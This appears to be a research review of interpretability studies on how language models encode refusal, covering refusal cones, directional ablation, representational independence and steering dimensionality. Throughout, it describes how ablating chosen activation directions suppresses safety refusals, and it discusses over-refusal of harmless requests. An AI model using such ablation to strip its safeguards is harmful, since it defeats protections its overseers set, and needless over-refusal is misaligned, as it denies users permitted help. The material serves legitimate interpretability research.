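In Qwen3 8B, ablating one direction had little effect on refusals, whichever method found it, while ablating five of the RFM-AGOP directions suppressed most of them. Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. The results from the four Qwen3 models fit this suggestion, but the 14B model kept refusing most requests after every intervention, so the methods may just work less well on larger models. The 14B model also lost accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and Winninger can't yet explain why.

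The comparison with cone optimisation is imperfect. Winninger compressed the models to fit them on a laptop and trained the cones on different data from the original. More importantly, he removed several directions together, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues removed one sampled direction at a time to test whether each works alone. His experiment is closer to measuring steering dimensionality, the number of directions needed to control refusal reliably.

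The later RFM-AGOP directions also do not meet the definition of a refusal cone. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first eigenvector induced refusals of harmless requests. Adding the second induced some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. This reverses the pattern in the Qwen 2.5 cones, where inducing refusals was easier than suppressing them. Winninger does not know whether the cause is an error in his implementation or a misunderstanding of the shape of the refusal subspace.

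The training signal may explain part of the difference. Cone optimisation trains directions to change the model's replies, while RFM-AGOP finds directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. A direction could help separate the requests without being able to produce a refusal. Winninger cautions that it is unclear what his subspace represents or how it relates to the ones other methods find. Two methods that each return five directions may have found different ones, so agreement on the number would not confirm either result.

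### Whether a cone makes refusal multi-dimensional

The imagined model with two entries has a two-dimensional cone, but whether it refuses depends only on the sum of those entries. A direction passes both tests if it raises this sum when added and accounts for enough of it on harmful requests. So a cone does not imply that more than one quantity controls refusal.

If refusal depended on a single quantity, the worst directions would also be weaker in larger cones. Suppose the model's activation vector has five entries, each equal to 3 for harmful requests, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 10. Ablating the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) lowers the sum from 15 to 0. Ablating one basis direction lowers it only to 12, so the model still refuses. Ablation therefore works for directions in the middle of the cone but fails for those at its edges, as in the real models. Several separate mechanisms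 could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

A behaviour that depends on one number at the output can still have a large cone inside the model. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the cone method to judgements of simple factual statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They allowed the model to reply only "Yes" or "No", so its reply depended on the difference between the scores of those two words, and they still found five-dimensional cones. Ablating directions sampled from these cones made Qwen2.5 7B switch from a correct to an incorrect answer 100% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B 97% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% at two dimensions to 27% at five, much as its refusal cones weakened.

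The same experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the search. In Qwen2.5 3B, the switching rate was 45% for the two-dimensional cone but 79% for the four-dimensional one. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional cones, so the optimisation probably missed a better two-dimensional one. However, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews, which is some evidence that cones reflect the model and are not just a product of optimisation. They could not interpret any of the basis directions in their truth cones.

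Low similarity between working directions is also weak evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, only one basis direction in each truth cone had any similarity to the difference-in-means direction, and Yu and colleagues conclude that difference-in-means captures just one facet of truth. The other cosines were a few billionths, whereas unrelated directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have cosines with a magnitude of around 0.02. The near-exact zeros therefore probably come from how the procedure constructs the basis.

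*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result. Its method controls refusal by rotating activations and is trained without using the refusal direction. The learned rotations moved the activations of DeepSeek-R1-7B to places far from that direction. The paper does not treat this as evidence that one direction is insufficient, because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. To show that one direction is insufficient, researchers would have to force the rotation towards the refusal direction and measure how much control they lose.

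*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also provides direct evidence that different directions feed into a shared process. It traces which connections inside a model carry the effect of a steering vector. Refusal vectors obtained in different ways acted through functionally similar pathways, and about 10% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce their effect. If later layers convert many different steering vectors into the same signal, many directions should work even if the model has only one mechanism for refusing. However, this evidence concerns steering, and ablation may give different results. When Joad and colleagues steered with directions from different kinds of refusal, all produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but ablation revealed several components.

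Wollschläger and colleagues' best evidence for more than one refusal mechanism is that different directions seem to work on different requests. They sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and scored each request by the most effective one. For comparison, they ablated a single optimised direction, randomly sampled the same number of replies, and scored each request by the most effective reply. Varying the direction gave a higher suppression rate when there were few samples, but this advantage disappeared with many samples, as random variation between replies came to matter more. They infer that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal.

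But directions can be complementary even when refusal depends on a single number. In the two-entry model with its threshold of 4, suppose one harmful request gives (5, 1) and another gives (1, 5). Ablating (1, 0) lowers the first request's sum to 1, so the model answers it, but leaves the second's at 5, so the model still refuses. Ablating (0, 1) does the reverse, because the requests differ in which entry is large. The result in Gemma 2 2B is therefore good evidence that harmful requests trigger refusal through more than one direction, but much weaker evidence that the model makes the decision in more than one way.

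To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know whether ablating one refusal direction affects another. If the directions belong to one process, ablating one should usually change how strongly the other appears in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other unchanged, and they then searched for refusal directions that meet this condition.

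## When two refusal directions count as independent

Ablating either one of two refusal directions can stop a model from refusing, even when the directions are at right angles to each other. If they were separate ways of refusing, the model should still be able to refuse with the remaining one. Whether it can depends on how later layers use the two directions, and three toy networks illustrate the main possibilities.

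### A chain, a conjunction and a disjunction

Each network has a residual stream with two entries. Let r be the direction along the first entry and v the direction along the second. Harmless requests leave both entries at 0 and harmful requests bring both to 3, but the networks differ in how this happens and in when they refuse:

- Chain: an early layer writes 3 along r, and a later layer copies that value to v. The model refuses if v exceeds 1.
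- Conjunction: an early layer writes 3 along r and 3 along v. The model refuses only if both exceed 1.
- Disjunction: an early layer again writes 3 along each. The model refuses if either exceeds 1.

The table shows how the model responds to a harmful request under ablation, and to a harmless request when an experimenter adds three units of one direction at an early layer.

| Network | Ablate r | Ablate v | Ablate both | Add r | Add v |
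|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | answers | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Conjunction | answers | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| Disjunction | refuses | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |

The puzzle assumes a disjunction, in which either direction alone can cause refusal. Someone who ablated one direction at a time in that network would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the conjunction, refusal requires both directions, so ablating either one stops refusal, but adding only one doesn't cause it because the other is still at 0.

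Refusal directions in real models pass both tests, which rules out a strict conjunction and a strict disjunction. A chain fits these results, even though it contains only one mechanism, and so does the earlier network that refuses when its two entries add up to more than 4. An experimenter can tell the two apart by ablating r and measuring v, which drops from 3 to 0 in the chain but stays at 3 in the network that adds its entries.

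### Why right angles are not enough

At the moment of ablation, orthogonality does protect the other direction. Removing v from an activation x changes its projection onto r to

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v)

The last term is zero when r and v are at right angles. When they overlap, ablating one also removes part of the other. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports different but overlapping directions for refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Ablating a general refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 65% to 20%. It also suppressed some over-refusal, but removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

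However, the equation covers only one layer. Later layers respond non-linearly to the changed activation, so they may write less along r than they otherwise would.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that this does happen. They trained a refusal direction constrained to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each direction separately on 128 harmful requests. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the direction they had not ablated. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. In other models, ablating orthogonal refusal directions also strongly affected the difference-in-means direction. In a simple chain, ablating v leaves r at 3, so the effect would not be mutual. Successive layers probably read from both directions and write to both.

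This result led them to define representational independence. Let xₗ be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and let xₗ∖v be the activation at the same layer in a run where the experimenter ablates v at every layer. The directions r and v are representationally independent if, for every layer l,

cos(xₗ, r) = cos(xₗ∖v, r) and cos(xₗ, v) = cos(xₗ∖r, v)

Because the condition applies at every layer, it also detects effects that pass through non-linear steps or build up gradually. Using cosines instead of projections introduces a usually small error. Ablating v shortens the activation, so its cosine with r rises slightly even if its projection onto r stays the same. For example, if the activation has a cosine of 0.2 with v, ablation shortens it by about 2%.

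A more important limitation is that the definition follows only the two directions themselves. The directions r and v can be fully independent even if both feed into a third direction that determines whether the model refuses, as in the network that adds two values. Representational independence therefore rules out a chain but not a shared final decision.

### The independent directions in real models

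Two directions in a real model are unlikely to meet the condition exactly. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a penalty to their search: the squared differences between the two sides of each equation, averaged over layers. They left out the last tenth of the layers because applying the penalty near the output constrained the model's replies too much. Directions that the search returns as independent may still affect each other in those layers.

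They looked for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of every direction already found. Results varied a lot between runs, so for each new direction they trained five candidates and kept the one that worked best on validation requests. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either the first independent direction or the difference-in-means direction barely changed how strongly the other appeared.

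All the directions suppressed refusals significantly better than random vectors, but each tended to be weaker than the one before. Even the first was fairly weak. Wollschläger and colleagues put its suppression rate at around 36% in one experiment, about half the average for the difference-in-means direction across their seven models. They suggest that the decline may occur because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, which makes the search harder, or because the models contain only a limited number of directions that contribute independently.

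Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The suppression rate rose with each added direction, exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction once they ablated four, and rose more slowly after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one. The researchers conclude that the independent directions belong to distinct mechanisms.

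The steady improvement rules out some alternatives. In a simple chain, ablating a second direction would add nothing, and in a strict disjunction, the model would keep refusing until every direction was gone. But a model that adds all the directions into one total and compares it with a single threshold could also produce steady improvement. Suppose that five directions contribute equally to the total, that the model refuses when the total exceeds 10, and that three harmful requests have totals of 12, 16 and 24. Ablating one direction removes a fifth of each total, which leaves 9.6, 12.8 and 19.2, so the model answers only the first request. With two directions gone, the totals are 7.2, 9.6 and 14.4, and it answers two requests. With three gone, it answers all three.

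The comparison with difference-in-means directions doesn't show whether independence matters either. Vectors from different layers of one model may be near-copies of each other, so ablating a second one would remove little more than ablating the first. A better control would be several orthogonal refusal directions that are not representationally independent. If ablating those together worked as well as ablating independent ones, independence would not matter. Winninger's results suggest that it might not, since ablating five RFM-AGOP directions worked better than ablating one, and his method does not select for independence.

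### Directions that a model may not use by itself

A search that selects directions by their effect on the output might also return a direction that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen with activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value on a different prompt.

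In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x and depends entirely on the third value. The first value is disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if something made it nonzero.

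The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the disconnected and the dormant values. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1). Patching along this direction with its value for an input of 5 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, so patching along this direction also changes the dormant value, which affects the output.

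Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. Removing the third value also gives 0. Adding the direction raises the output, so it would pass both tests that researchers use for refusal directions. The direction is also at right angles to the third value, and ablating either leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. The two would therefore count as independent if judged by projections, even though the network normally uses only the third value.

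Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". Patching along an optimised direction inside one MLP layer removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the layer's whole activation did not reduce that preference. When they dropped the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. For an optimised direction in the residual stream, dropping the disconnected part reduced the effect only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that the patch reverses the preference on average.

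They argue that the residual stream, where refusal directions lie, is less prone to this problem. Difference-in-means should also be less exposed than optimisation. A dormant direction has about the same value on both sets of prompts, so subtracting one average from the other mostly cancels it out. Optimisation can still find such a direction, because any direction that produces the target replies meets its objective.

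Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They show that the toy network's third value, which both sides regard as genuine, also fails the check. When its disconnected part is removed, patching from an input of 1 to an input of 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the same network can be described as copying its input in more than one way, with some of the copies cancelling. Makelov and colleagues agree that the labels are arbitrary in the toy network, but they find a similar redescription implausible in their real examples because it would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

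The relevant test for a refusal direction is whether its normal variation helps to cause refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own directions, and reply that some inputs change how strongly an independent direction is present in the activations. This shows that the direction can vary without an experimenter's intervention. But the same evidence would not expose the misleading direction in the toy network, because the projection onto that direction also changes with the input.

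### Smaller directions that raise or lower a dominant one

Researchers can also find directions that a model uses by looking at what safety training changes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, further trained a Llama 3.1 8B chat model to refuse adversarial prompts. They recorded its activations on the same prompts before and after this training, and fitted the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones. They then split the change this map describes into orthogonal directions, ordered by size.

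In the later layers, the largest of these directions predicted refusal well. To interpret the smaller ones, Pan and colleagues used relevance propagation, which traces a value back through the network and divides it among the earlier values that contributed to it. At layer 14, the second-largest direction responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". The fifth-largest responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts.

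The hypothetical-narrative and role-play directions are both orthogonal to the dominant direction at layer 14, but both affect the dominant direction at layer 25. The hypothetical-narrative direction contributes negatively, with a relevance score of −0.108, and the role-play direction contributes positively, with a score of 0.094. The dominant direction at layer 14 contributes far more than either, with a score of 0.517.

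Relevance scores estimate influence, and the results of interventions are consistent with them. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions together, the projection onto the dominant direction moved away from its usual value on harmful requests, and the model refused less often. Removing only the sixth direction at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of adversarial prompts but left its other refusals intact. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse.

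These directions behave much more like steps in one process than like independent mechanisms. They have distinct meanings and affect different requests, but they work at least partly by changing the same later signal. Pan and colleagues' method finds only what the extra training changed, so it may miss directions that the original chat model already used to refuse. According to their appendix, one version of the training also taught the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so the dominant direction in that version may represent the label rather than refusal.

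### Backup features

A model could also have a second refusal direction that becomes active only when the first one fails. Ablating the first would then activate the second, and the model would keep refusing. Researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report evidence of it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which Joad and colleagues also used to compare features across kinds of refusal. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they took the features whose directions lie closest to the refusal direction and kept only those whose ablation substantially changed the probability of "I", the word that usually begins a refusal. Ablating the features they kept suppressed refusals on 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features suppressed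 refusals on none of the prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma.

Many of the features Prakash and colleagues had kept were inactive on the prompts (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, but when they left these features out of the ablation, the number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They infer that the inactive features become active when the others are ablated.

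It is less clear whether these features are backups for refusal. In Llama, 74% of them became active on template tokens after the ablation, nearly all on the token that marks the start of the text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at that first token cannot depend on the request. Features that switch on there are reacting to the ablation, not to harmful content. The link to refusal is stronger in Gemma. When Prakash and colleagues set the silent features to moderately high values, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher values it refused to discuss it. The exact counts may change in a replication, because sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features.

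A model can keep refusing after a direction is ablated even if it has no second route to refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating a single direction removed refusal cleanly in two model families but only halved it in a third family. That experiment stopped only one layer from writing the direction, so other layers could still have written it and caused the remaining refusals.

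Backup directions are also a problem for counting independent directions. If ablating r activates a previously dormant direction v, the two are not representationally independent, because the definition treats an increase in v the same as a decrease. Wollschläger and colleagues' search would penalise such a pair, so it could miss a second direction that keeps the model refusing after the first is ablated.

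## How many directions are needed to control refusal

A refusal cone contains many directions that can each control refusal alone, so researchers can't infer from its dimension how many they need to use together. If every direction in a five-dimensional cone works, for example, they need only one.

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. They score each intervention by its steerability, which is the share of replies that change in the intended way and are still coherent. Let S(k) be the steerability with k directions. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if

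S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t.

Control must improve, or at least not get worse, up to t directions, and further directions must add little. Both conditions must hold for addition, where the experimenter adds a weighted sum of the k directions, and for ablation, where the experimenter removes the activation's components along all k directions. The score at t must also be high. Otherwise useless directions would qualify, since their score stays near zero however many one uses.

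### One direction for harmful requests

Wang and colleagues tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety refusals, they took 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and computed the difference in activations within each pair. They then extracted k directions from the 200 difference vectors in three ways. K-means sorts the vectors into k groups and averages each group, so with one group it gives the difference-in-means direction. Singular value decomposition finds the k directions that best account for the differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference from each vector.

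One direction was enough to control refusal in both models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests about as often as adding several did. Ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions made replies less coherent, which lowered the score.

K-means, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis (PCA) all produced effective directions in Qwen, but PCA did not in Llama. PCA may fail because it subtracts the average difference between pairs before it looks for a direction. For example, if two pairs give the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1), the average is (5, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the direction the two pairs share.

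The result for safety refusals agrees with the 2024 finding, but each test set had only 50 prompts, so a second direction that added a few points would have gone unnoticed. Other models seem to need more than one direction. In Qwen3 8B, for example, Winninger had to ablate several directions to suppress most refusals. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports higher suppression rates with several related directions than with one.

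### Refusals that follow an instruction

Wang and colleagues also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, where a model declines a harmless request because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. To find directions for this kind of refusal, they had the model write refusing and compliant replies to 200 harmless questions, then compared the activations at the end of the replies.

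Five of these directions were not enough to control refusal. In Llama, ablating them had little effect in any of four tests, which combined harmful or harmless requests with different instructions to refuse. In Qwen, ablating them changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The directions from safety refusals did not help much either. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

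However, their method may have missed a simple direction. A model decides whether to refuse before it writes the reply, but the method uses activations from after the reply has ended. The directions may therefore represent "this text is a refusal" instead of "I am about to refuse". The test also requires the model to disobey an explicit instruction. If the model refuses because it is following instructions, ablating refusal directions might fail however many there are. So the experiment shows that the safety direction doesn't control every refusal, but it is weak evidence that general refusal needs more than five directions.

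### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared a wider range of refusals, all prompted by the request itself. They took 11 categories of request from four published datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests the model can't fulfill, either because it lacks the ability or because they treat it as a person ("humanizing" requests). Two cover requests that give too little information to answer, and the last covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

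Each category's difference-in-means direction came from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2 9B, directions from different samples of the same category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so 32 prompts gave a stable estimate. Directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, with a high of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes and a low of −0.06 between incomplete requests and over-refusals. The safety, policy and over-refusal directions formed one cluster, and the other four formed a second.

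A cosine of 0.5 isn't good evidence of a shared refusal component, even though it is far above chance for random directions. For ten of the categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted an average computed from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two difference vectors then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the categories have nothing else in common. Values far from 0.5 are more informative, such as the 0.92 above and the cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 between one of the safety directions and the four directions in the second cluster.

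The categories could also differ in topic rather than in the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues found that every category covered many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the relevant count by at most 7, which could be chance.

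### The same trade-off, but different explanations

To compare the effects of adding these directions, Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 prompts that should be refused and 100 harmless ones. The unmodified model had handled half of each group wrongly. At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92 to 100% of the prompts that should be refused and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the directions had similar effects in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, but the one for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen.

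Directions that make a model refuse everything can't be told apart, so lower steering strengths are a better test. At a strength of 30 in Gemma, over-refusal ranged from 38% for three of the directions in the second cluster to 82% for the professional advice direction. Most of this difference comes from the strength each direction needs to produce a similar effect. Seven directions produced over-refusal rates between 60 and 71% at one of the tested strengths, some at 30 and others at 60. At those strengths, all seven made the model refuse 95 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse. The trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusal therefore looks nearly the same across directions, though the correct refusal rates are so close to 100% that they could hide modest differences.

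The directions changed how the model explained its refusals. A model steered along the humanizing direction, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, said it was an AI and could not act in the real world. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand the question. Joad and colleagues classified the steered replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, every refusal under the humanizing direction cited the model's limitations, and every refusal under the professional-advice direction cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common explanation under the humanizing direction, at 48%.

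### Ablation depends on which prompts define the direction

Joad and colleagues also ablated each direction and tested the models on previously refused requests from all 11 categories. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model answered after ablation.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (median of 11 directions) | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
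| Equal numbers from all 11 categories (mean of 5 samples) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions from the categories, with clear refusals (mean of 5 samples) | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| A selection from the WildGuardMix dataset only | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

Their main results compare the weak single-category directions with directions from mixed prompts, which suppressed 69.5 to 87.1% of refusals. They take this as evidence that the categories share a common core. But their appendix shows that these figures come from whichever way of choosing prompts worked best for each model. For Llama and Gemma, that was the best of five samples of short questions with clear refusals. For Qwen, it was the selection from WildGuardMix, which isn't a mixture of the categories. Directions from an equal mixture of the categories suppressed only 35 to 46% of refusals on average.

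WildGuardMix also supplied one of the 11 single-category directions. Ablating that direction in Gemma suppressed 1.8% of refusals, while ablating the direction from the selected prompts in the same dataset suppressed 75.8%. Mixing categories therefore can't be the main reason that some directions work so much better than others. Poor transfer between categories doesn't fully explain the difference either, because ablating the hate-speech direction suppressed only 0.6% of Gemma's refusals across the safety, policy and over-refusal categories, which include hate speech itself. Arditi and colleagues chose each model's vector from many candidates by its effect on refusals, and these results suggest that this selection matters a great deal.

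The refusals that remained after the most effective ablations are better evidence for several components. In Gemma, the best direction suppressed 97% of refusals in the safety, policy and over-refusal categories but only 41% in the other four. The gap was smaller in Llama (79% and 52%) and Qwen (92% and 76%).

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that the categories share. For each category, they ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories.

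They describe these features as a reusable core, plus a long tail of specialised features for particular topics or styles of refusal, such as legal disclaimers or short replies like "I don't understand". In this account, the directions differ because each combines the core with different specialised features. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while adding random sets of features had much weaker effects.

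The overlap may exaggerate how much the categories share. Sparse autoencoders use few features for each activation; the one in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, for example, uses 50 out of 32,768. If far fewer than 1,000 features distinguish refused from answered prompts, the remaining features in each list are nearly tied and could overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal. Comparing every category with the same pool of harmless prompts would also make the lists more alike.

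It isn't clear what the shared features represent either. When GPT-4 labelled features from the prompts that activated them most, one feature received three different descriptions. It seemed to respond to requests with missing input in the combined data, to requests about malware and doxxing in the crime prompts, and to requests to translate attached media in the unsupported requests. The steering results are better evidence of a common effect on refusal than the overlap is.

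### Refusing because the model cannot know the answer

Two experiments with closely matched prompts found more overlap between safety refusals and other kinds. In one, reported in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared refusals of ambiguous questions, questions about things the model can't know, and harmful requests. They changed only the part of each prompt that called for a refusal. For example, they turned "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" into a question about a made-up novel. In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting the direction for any one kind of refusal in the middle layers also changed how often the model refused for the other two reasons. Random vectors had no such effect. Directions from unmatched datasets had consistently weaker effects, so some of the apparent differences between kinds of refusal may come from the prompts.

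In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the directions for these two kinds of refusal overlap. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic: one the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models from three families, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the network.

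Son and colleagues then split each of the two directions into a component along their midpoint and a remainder. The shared component had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine alone, so they add no evidence beyond it. Any two directions with a cosine of 0.75 have components of about 0.94 and 0.35, and even two orthogonal directions have a "shared" component of 0.71.

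The overlap was also asymmetric. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction contains more of the shared refusal signal. The topics may partly explain the asymmetry, because they include access to personal data and misuse of computers. A request for a fictional person's phone number is unanswerable, but it can also look like an invasion of privacy, so some knowledge refusals may have been partly about safety.

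*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether knowledge refusals have a single direction. It compares three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, which came from a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder feature, and an optimisation that maximised the probability of words that begin refusals. The three were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Adding any of them on questions that the model had answered wrongly made nearly all the replies begin like its usual refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"), but only about a third were actual refusals.

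Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, gave about the same rate. These directions seem to have equivalent effects because they all change the first word. They come from the end of the network, so we can't infer from this result whether earlier layers have one route to refusal or several. The experiments also didn't compare these directions with the safety direction, so we don't know whether they overlap with it.

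### One decision, several reasons

Joad and colleagues found directions that differ, yet adding any of them has much the same effect. As with refusal cones, a single quantity that controls refusal could produce both results. Suppose a model's activation has three entries, and the model refuses when they add up to more than 4. Harmful requests give (6, 0, 0), unclear ones (0, 6, 0), unanswerable ones (0, 0, 6), and ordinary ones (0, 0, 0).

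The difference-in-means directions for the three reasons are orthogonal, but adding six units of any of them makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Ablating the first direction stops only the safety refusals, since the other kinds don't depend on the first entry. The direction computed from an equal mixture of all three kinds of request is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Ablating it turns (6, 0, 0) into (4, −2, −2), whose entries add up to 0, so the model answers. The model also answers the other two kinds of request after this ablation. Later layers could use the largest entry to choose an explanation, such as citing harm or asking for clarification, without changing whether the model refuses.

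This model has a steering dimensionality of one, although it represents three reasons for refusing and counting orthogonal category directions would give three. Controlling the explanation as well as the refusal takes more than one direction, because the experimenter has to raise a different entry for each explanation.

The imagined model is probably close to how real models choose between answering and refusing, at least for steering by addition. *What Drives Representation Steering?* also supports this, as it found that different steering vectors act through similar pathways. The ablation results fit less well. In the imagined model, ablating the mixed direction stops all three kinds of refusal, but ablating the best direction in Gemma left more than half of the refusals in the second cluster. Real models may have another route to refusal that doesn't pass through the shared quantity, or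 difference-in-means may have given only a rough estimate of the right direction.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by optimising one direction to suppress every kind of refusal, much as Wollschläger and colleagues did for harmful requests. If the best single direction left many refusals but the best pair of directions left few, refusal in this broader sense would have a steering dimensionality of two. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Joad and colleagues optimised their directions this way, so the steering dimensionality of refusal in general remains unknown.

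A model can also represent a reason not to answer that has little effect on whether it refuses. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), but that models often answer anyway. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible from answerable questions before the reply began. When one question of each kind was compared, the impossible one scored higher along this direction about 94% of the time.

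The average cosine between this recognition direction and the safety-refusal direction was 0.087 after Du and Hu removed from the recognition direction the 100 dimensions along which answerable prompts varied most. Without that step, the average was 0.24 and the highest value was 0.78. They attribute most of the difference to shared topic, format and sentence structure, but the result depends on which part of the activation one compares.

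The models hardly ever refused impossible questions, so the low cosine doesn't show that they have a separate direction for refusing them. Du and Hu checked 50 impossible questions for each combination of model and subject in their steering experiments, and found essentially no plain refusals. Adding the recognition direction to Mistral 7B made it treat answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did, but the model still rarely used phrases such as "I cannot".

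## Judging a request harmful and refusing it as separate representations

Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) conclude that the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that each is easiest to read at a different token of the prompt. They looked for cases where a model answers a request that it represents as harmful, or refuses one that it represents as harmless. Models often show a similar mismatch in mathematics, where they try to answer questions that they represent as impossible.

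Zhao and colleagues observed that the models they tested refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt left out the chat template tokens that normally follow the request. Those tokens are the same for every request, so they add no information about harm. The researchers infer that refusal often forms while the model processes them. They therefore compared activations at the instruction token, where the request ends, with those at the post-instruction token, where the template ends.

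### Two mismatched groups of requests

Researchers usually compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so harmfulness and refusal vary together. Zhao and colleagues added harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. The table shows where these two added groups should lie at a token that represents only harmfulness and at one that represents only refusal.

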